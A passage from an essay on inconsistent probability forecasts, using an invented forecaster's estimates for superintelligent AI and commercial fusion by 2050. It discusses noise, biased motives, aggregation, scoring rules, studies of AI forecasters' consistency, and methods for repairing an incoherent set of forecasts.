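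p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

Noise pulls forecasts towards 50%. If forecasters have a 10% chance of misreading each case they remember or imagine, those for whom the event happens in 5% of cases will answer 14% on average, and those for whom it happens in 70% will answer 66%.

This simple model reproduces several of the odd patterns above. Estimates for an event and its opposite sum to 100% on average, because the two distortions cancel. Estimates for three options that cover every possibility sum to 100% plus d, or 110% in this example, even if the descriptions have no influence. The excess over 100% that *Support Theory* attributes to fuller descriptions could therefore be partly noise. To separate the effect of fuller descriptions from noise, we would describe one event briefly to some people and in detail to others, and ask each person for a single number. Noise alone should not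 make the two groups' averages differ.

Noise can also make a narrower event seem more likely than a wider one. If the two probabilities are close, noise will reverse their order nearly half the time, but it shouldn't do so more than half the time. In the heart attack experiment, 65% of the students got the order wrong. Costello and Watts account for such results by assuming that people make more errors when they judge combinations. That is plausible, but it makes the model easier to fit to any result.

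Their best evidence comes from this combination of four estimates:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

This combination of four estimates equals zero for coherent forecasts. In the simple model it also averages zero, because each estimate contains one d and the four cancel. Costello and Watts found averages close to zero in people who broke other rules of probability, which would be hard to explain by systematic bias alone.

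To test whether Ruth's answers are noisy, we would ask her again after she has forgotten her first ones. If her settled belief about fusion were 29.5%, an error rate of 10% would make her answers vary around an average of 33.6%. Chance could explain a single answer of 5%, but almost certainly not three in a row.

### Money, reputation and advocacy

People who make public forecasts may want to influence their audience. A fusion company that needs investors has a reason to name an early date, while a campaigner for solar subsidies has a reason to stress fusion's delays. Saying that superintelligence is close may attract money for the leader of an AI company and attention for someone who wants strict regulation.

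These pressures can make a person's forecasts inconsistent when that person speaks to two audiences, but they can also hide an inconsistency. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and backs Helion, so he has financial reasons for optimism about both AI and fusion. A high forecast for each would pass every test in the earlier sections.

The 2022 tournament offers indirect evidence that people forecast more freely when nobody will check the result soon. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. They might have believed that the danger would come later, so the pattern doesn't show that they exaggerated.

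A forecast that changes with the audience is a clearer sign that the forecaster's interests influenced it. We could compare the forecast in an executive's speech with one she gives anonymously, or with the penalty her company will accept for late delivery. If her interests influenced the public forecast, it should differ in the direction that benefits her, whereas random error could shift it either way.

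Having a stake in a forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster is insincere. People who think fusion is close are more likely to found fusion companies, so we would expect these companies to forecast early dates even if everyone in them were honest.

### Contradictions that no one person holds

Sometimes there is no muddled forecaster to find. AI researchers forecast AI and fusion engineers forecast fusion, and a reader then puts the two numbers together. In this invented example each group also has a view of the other's field:

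| Event by 2050 | AI researchers | Fusion engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 70% | 10% |
| Commercial fusion, if the AI arrives | 40% | 32% |
| Commercial fusion, if it doesn't | 5% | 2% |
| Commercial fusion overall | 29.5% | 5% |

Each column is coherent. But a journalist who asks each group only about its own subject will report 70% for superintelligent AI and 5% for fusion. Those two numbers imply that fusion has at most about a 7% chance if the AI arrives, although both groups put that chance above 30%. The groups disagree about how likely the AI is, but the journalist's pair of numbers makes them look pessimistic about what AI could do for fusion.

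The same thing can happen inside one panel, because a median treats each question separately. Suppose three people divide their probability among three dates for commercial fusion:

| Forecaster | By 2050 | 2050 to 2100 | After 2100 or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Ben | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Chloe | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| **Median** | **30%** | **30%** | **30%** | **90%** |

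Each person's forecasts sum to 100%, but the panel's medians sum to 90%. The median for the date Ann thinks most likely is not her own forecast, and the same is true for Ben and Chloe, so the panel's summary leaves out everyone's strongest opinion. Averaging the forecasts instead would give 33.3% for each date and a total of 100%.

Checking each panelist's answers shows whether a contradiction is of this kind. If each person's answers are consistent, the contradiction comes from the way they were summarised. More discussion among the panelists may not remove it, because careful people can go on disagreeing. Karger describes a later project in which 22 people, some alarmed about AI and some sceptical, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. The two groups put the chance that AI better than humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by 2100 at 88% and 90%.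 But at the start the alarmed group put the chance of extinction from AI by then at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and by the end their estimates were barely closer.

A single person can also end up with a contradiction like the journalist's by trusting experts. If Ruth took her 70% from an AI researcher and her 5% from a fusion engineer, she deferred to the right expert each time, but neither expert believes both numbers.

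### What to ask Ruth

The order of the questions matters because any mention of AI may change what the expert says about fusion. It makes sense to repeat the original question first and leave the questions that mention AI until last.

| Question | A telling answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of commercial fusion by 2050? (asked again weeks later) | "15%", and "8%" the next time | Random error |
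| In how many of 1,000 possible futures does it arrive by 2050? | "Two or three" | Answer format |
| How likely is it before 2040, in the 2040s, in the 2050s, and later or never? | The first two sum to 20% | The way the question divides up time |
| Where did your 70% and 5% come from? | "An AI survey and a physicist I trust" | Two people's views combined |
| Which past cases did you have in mind? | "Every fusion date I've ever heard" | Different reference classes |
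| Would you give the same numbers anonymously? | "I'd go higher on fusion" | Money, reputation or advocacy |
| Did the futures you pictured contain superintelligent AI? | "No, I was thinking about reactors" | Isolation |

An inconsistency may have more than one cause. Ruth might have forgotten about AI and also chosen 5% because it is a comfortable round number for something unlikely. She might instead give a good reason for doubting fusion even with superintelligent AI, such as the AI arriving late or solar power being cheaper. In that case, she should reconsider her 40% forecast rather than her 5%.

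Arithmetic alone can't show which of Ruth's four forecasts should change. They become coherent if she raises her forecast for fusion from 5% to 29.5%, but also if she keeps it at 5% and lowers her forecast for fusion with the AI from 40% to 5%.

Finding the cause of an inconsistency helps, but it may not show which forecast to trust. If Ruth forgot about AI, we have a reason to distrust her 5%. But she gave her 40% in answer to a question that included a plausible cause of fusion's success, much as the forecasters in Istanbul were given the invasion of Poland as a cause. The question may have corrected an oversight, or it may have made a good story seem more likely than it is.

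A contradiction also does not show bad faith. The forecasters in Istanbul had nothing obvious to gain from overestimating the chance of an invasion of Poland, and the students had no stake in the age of heart attack patients. Someone who wanted to mislead an audience about fusion could make sure their probabilities were consistent before presenting them.

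## Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate, and how to repair a set of forecasts

Someone whose forecasts contradict one another can always replace them with a coherent set that is certain to score better. However, the certain gain is often tiny, and most of the repairs a person would naturally make don't guarantee a better score.

### The guaranteed gain

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 40% chance. These sum to 110%, so she takes five points off each. The table shows her summed squared error before and after. (The Brier score divides this sum by the number of forecasts.)

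| | 70% and 40% | 65% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.250 | 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 |
| It doesn't | 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.850 | 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845 |

Her error falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. De Finetti worked out this connection between coherence and squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a more general version. For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set can be beaten in this way. Their proof covers all continuous "proper" scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects her best score if she states what she believes. The Brier score is proper. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.2425 if she says 65%. The absolute difference between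 forecast and outcome is not proper, because she would expect a smaller difference if she exaggerated to 65%.

Plotting the two forecasts as a point on a graph shows why the correction works. Perfect forecasts would be the point (1, 0) if the event happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those points. The pair 70% and 40% lies off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends. The forecaster's summed squared error is the squared distance from her pair to whichever end turns out to be right, so the move reduces her error whether or not the event happens. The reduction is at least the squared length of the move, which here is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

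Knowing more about the event improves accuracy far more than this does. A forecaster with good reason to say 90% and 10% would have an error of only 0.02 if the event happened.

Few repairs are guaranteed to reduce the total error. Only coherent pairs whose first number is between about 64.6% and 65.2% beat the original whether or not the event happens. If the forecaster trusts her 70% and lowers the 40% to 30%, her error falls from 0.25 to 0.18 if the event happens but rises from 0.85 to 0.98 if it doesn't. Even a repair that is guaranteed to reduce the total error can make one of the two forecasts worse, as changing 70% to 65% does if the event happens.

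### Whether coherent people forecast better

The theorem compares a person's forecasts with a corrected version of the same forecasts, so it doesn't show whether coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that those studies were too small to detect one and measured coherence in a way that let errors in opposite directions cancel. They cite later work that did find a link, including a 2017 study in which superforecasters were more coherent than other forecasters.

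A more practical test is whether a group's average improves when coherent members count for more. Researchers usually measure incoherence as the distance d to the nearest coherent set, which is about 0.07 for the pair 70% and 40%. One common formula then gives each person this weight:

weight = e^(−βd)

The constant β sets how much incoherence lowers a person's weight. A perfectly coherent person always has a weight of 1. The person who said 70% and 40% has a weight of about 0.49 if β is 10 and less than 0.001 if β is 100.

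*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) presents a way to combine forecasts from experts who contradict themselves or skip questions. According to Collins and colleagues, giving coherent experts more weight made the paper's sports and economic forecasts more accurate. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) tests a similar approach on nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility gave more accurate results than making the forecasts coherent without weights.

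*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports that giving more weight to more coherent forecasts improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. In the study, 58 students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, the statements about the moon landing were that Neil Armstrong was the first man to walk on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was.

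Collins and colleagues reanalysed those answers, along with 2,858 people's answers to a puzzle about two species of turtle. Weighting by coherence cut the average error by up to 21.4% for general knowledge and 38.0% for the turtles. These are the best results from many combinations of group size and formula. The turtle puzzle also favoured the method, because people could calculate the right answers from the information given using the rules of probability, so being coherent was almost the same as being right.

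On general knowledge questions, by contrast, a student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give the statements 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which is coherent without any effort. Coherence therefore helps identify the people who know the answer. This would explain why the method worked better when dozens of other questions separated the related statements. When the four came in a row, a student who knew nothing about the moon landing could still make the numbers add up.

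This is harder to apply to forecasts for 2050, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. If Ruth's forecasts are coherent, that may be because she has thought about AI and fusion together, but it can't be because she remembers the answers.

The same study gives other reasons for caution:

- Coherence on one topic was a weak guide to accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small and inconsistent.
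- Four people in the turtle study answered 50% to everything, which happened to be coherent. In groups of 100 with very strong weighting, such people sometimes made the average worse.
- The study measured accuracy by the plain gap between answer and truth. On true-or-false questions this measure rewards exaggeration, so part of the 21.4% may come from giving more weight to confident people.

Superforecasters' coherence gave them no visible advantage in the 2022 tournament on existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The experts' knowledge may have made up for weaker forecasting habits, but the result suggests that coherence is at most one of the things that make forecasts accurate.

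### Evidence from AI forecasters

AI forecasters are easier to test than people. They can answer thousands of related questions, and researchers can ask each question in a fresh session so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that on 10.9% of question pairs, GPT-4 seriously broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. It seriously broke Bayes' rule, which requires P(A|B) × P(B) to equal P(B|A) × P(A), on 58.8% of question sets. When they told it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, failures on opposites fell to 2.9%, but failures on Bayes' rule did not fall, so its forecasts had not become more consistent overall.

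The following year, Paleka and colleagues compared the consistency of several AI forecasters with their Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. The table gives the range of correlations across two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy rises exactly in step with consistency, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

| Rule | Correlation between consistency and accuracy |
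|---|---|
| P(A) × P(F given A) = P(A and F) | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| Opposites sum to 100% | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| Law of total probability | −0.11 to 0.77 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.49 to 0.85 |

Whether forecasts followed the law of total probability, which Ruth broke, was an unreliable guide to their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the overall link between consistency and accuracy exists because better AI models are both more consistent and more accurate. When they adjusted an AI's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

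Newer models show a similar link between consistency and accuracy. FutureSearch compared nine AI forecasting agents by how far it had to move their forecasts to make them consistent. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed an average change of 0.96 points per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85. Much of this could again be because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, so the result is better evidence that consistency can help identify good forecasters than that making a forecaster more consistent would improve its accuracy.

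### Why the reasons behind a forecast matter

Yuan and colleagues ran the most informative test of repairing forecasts in 2026. They took 1,587 questions released between May and July and added related questions to each, such as its opposite, rival outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 searched the web and answered every question separately, recording its reasons. The team then trained a smaller AI model to revise each group of forecasts after reading all the group's answers and reasons. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

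The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations of the rules fell by 82–90%. The comparisons with other methods show where the gain came from. The last column of this table covers rules that require a set of probabilities to sum to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Fall in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | 86% |
| Full method, without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | 52% |
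| Average of ten separate answers to each question | −6.6% | 42% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | 100% |
| Full method, without the recorded reasons | −2.7% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | 100% |

Removing the reasons eliminated most of the improvement in accuracy, but removing the reward for consistency did not reduce it. When the team gave GPT-5.1 the questions, the original numbers and the rules, but not the reasons, it produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the original ones.

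Yuan and colleagues explain this with an invented election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, and the nearest coherent set gives both outcomes a 45% chance. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it less accurate. A reader can't tell from the numbers which case applies, but might be able to tell from the forecaster's reasons, for example if one forecast relied on national polls and the other on how well the candidate's party was cooperating. A reader who knows both reasons can also use both kinds of evidence for each forecast.

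Averaging ten answers to the same question also worked well, which suggests that part of the gain comes from reducing random error. The difference between its 6.6% and the full method's 9.3% could be chance. I think the table is good evidence for examining reasons but weak evidence that consistency itself improves accuracy. The questions also resolved within weeks or months, so the percentages may not apply to forecasts for 2050.

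### Ways to repair a set of forecasts

Replacing a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set, called projection, requires only the forecast probabilities and a list of how the events are related. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that projection amounts to treating every forecast as equally noisy. The exact calculation becomes impractical for large panels, so they developed a faster method that repeatedly corrects small groups of related forecasts.

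Ruth's forecasts show how projection can go wrong. Her answers imply a 28% chance of both technologies and a 1.5% chance of fusion without superintelligent AI, so fusion should have a 29.5% chance, but she gives it only 5%. Closing the 24.5-point gap by changing all three numbers equally would push "fusion without AI" below zero, so the method sets it to zero and the other two numbers to 16.5%. The result is coherent, but it makes fusion impossible without superintelligent AI, which Ruth never suggested. Applying the same method to her four original answers gives fusion about a 20% chance instead, so the result also depends on how we express the forecasts.

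**Asking for conditional forecasts directly** prevents inconsistency. If Ruth gives only the chance of superintelligent AI, the chance of fusion with it and the chance of fusion without it, we can calculate her overall fusion forecast from those three probabilities, which are consistent whatever values she chooses. But mentioning AI may inflate her fusion forecast. The number of answers needed also grows quickly, because a complete set for n events requires 2ⁿ − 1, which is 7 for three technologies and 1,023 for ten.

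**Showing people their contradictions** lets them use their own reasons to decide which forecasts to revise. This only works if they are willing to answer again, as the experts in the economic survey were. Some people will change whichever number is easiest to change, or the one they think the organiser wants changed. It is best to record their first answers before explaining the rule, because coherence is weaker evidence of knowledge once people know the test.

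In **cross-impact analysis**, which Gordon and Helmer developed a few years after their RAND study, experts consider events in pairs. They give each event a starting probability, then estimate how much its arrival would raise or lower the probability of each of the others. Ten technologies need 10 starting probabilities and 90 estimates of influence, far fewer than the 1,023 probabilities needed to cover every combination. In a simple version, a computer picks an event at random, decides by chance whether it happens, adjusts the remaining probabilities and moves on to the next event. After thousands of runs, it counts how often each event happened.

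The results can depend on the order in which the program settles events. Suppose Ruth enters 70% for AI and 5% for fusion, and says AI would raise fusion to 40%. Fusion then happens in 29.5% of runs that settle AI first, but in only 5% of runs that settle fusion first, because AI comes too late to affect it. With a random order the average is about 17%, which reflects the program's design as much as Ruth's beliefs. Her 5% may also already allow for some help from AI, so the method may count that help twice. Estimates for pairs of technologies also can't capture every link, since AI might help fusion a lot only if cheap robots exist too.

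**A joint simulation** handles such links by modelling the technologies together. Each run might draw a date for superintelligent AI, set how soon robots become plentiful, shorten the remaining fusion work accordingly and calculate whether fusion plants can compete with solar power. The forecasts can't contradict one another, because they all come from counting the same runs. Ruth's table of AI arrival dates was a small version of this. A full simulation needs estimates of how long each step takes and how far AI could shorten it, and hardly anyone has made these. It can also give a false sense of precision, because running it thousands of times doesn't test its builder's assumptions, such as that robots will cut construction to two years.

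**Markets that price combinations** let many people contribute. For AI and fusion, traders would buy and sell four tickets: both technologies, AI only, fusion only and neither. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, can keep the four prices summing to a dollar. Paleka and colleagues describe a common design in which a trader who moves a price from p to q, on an event that then happens, earns:

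payment = w × ln(q / p)

Here w is the subsidy. With a subsidy of $100, a trader who raises the probability of fusion from 5% to 10% earns about $69 if fusion arrives and loses about $5 if it doesn't. But the trader must wait until 2050 to collect. Someone who expects a catastrophe also has little reason to bet on one, since she couldn't spend the winnings. And ten technologies have 1,024 combinations of arriving or not arriving, most of which would attract few traders, if any.

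For two technologies, I would ask for the conditional forecasts and the reasons behind them, then show the forecaster any contradiction. A simulation is worth the effort when several technologies affect one another and someone has good estimates for the individual steps. Projection is most useful for large panels, where nobody can discuss every contradiction and small errors are likely to be random.

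### Two repairs of Ruth's contradiction

Ruth's two simplest repairs are to raise her overall forecast for fusion to 29.5% or to lower her forecast for fusion if there is superintelligent AI to 5%. Neither changes her 70% forecast for superintelligent AI.

The next table compares their summed squared errors on three forecasts: fusion overall, fusion with AI and fusion without AI. Lower is better.

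| What happens by 2050 | Original forecasts | Nearest coherent set | Fusion raised to 29.5% | Fusion with AI lowered to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 1.83 |
| Superintelligent AI only | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| Commercial fusion only | 1.95 | 1.72 | 1.55 | 1.87 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.004 |

The nearest coherent set scores better than the original in every row, as the theorem guarantees, though by less than 0.03 in three of the four. Raising the fusion forecast scores much better than the nearest coherent set if fusion arrives, but worse than the original if it doesn't. Lowering the conditional forecast scores very well if fusion doesn't arrive, but worst of all if both technologies do. If Ruth is right about fusion without AI, raising the fusion forecast has a better expected score than lowering the conditional one when the true chance of fusion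 is above about 17%, and a worse one when it is below.

She can't use the rules of probability to decide which side of 17% is right. The second repair implies that superintelligent AI would make no difference to fusion's chances by 2050. To defend it, she would need evidence that the AI will come too late, that materials tests and construction will stay slow, or that cheap solar power will leave fusion without customers. To defend the first repair, she would need evidence that the AI will arrive early enough to help and will speed up physical work as well as calculation.

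Evidence of this kind can also move her part of the way toward one of the repaired sets. Suppose she considers the two sets equally plausible, which puts fusion at about 17%. By 2035, engineers might find a short test that reliably predicts years of neutron damage. She gives this a 60% chance if the first set is right, because an AI could then help fusion quickly, and a 20% chance if the second is. If engineers find such a test, the first set becomes three times as plausible as the second, and her fusion forecast rises to about 23%. If they don't, the second becomes twice as plausible as the first, and her forecast falls to about 13%.
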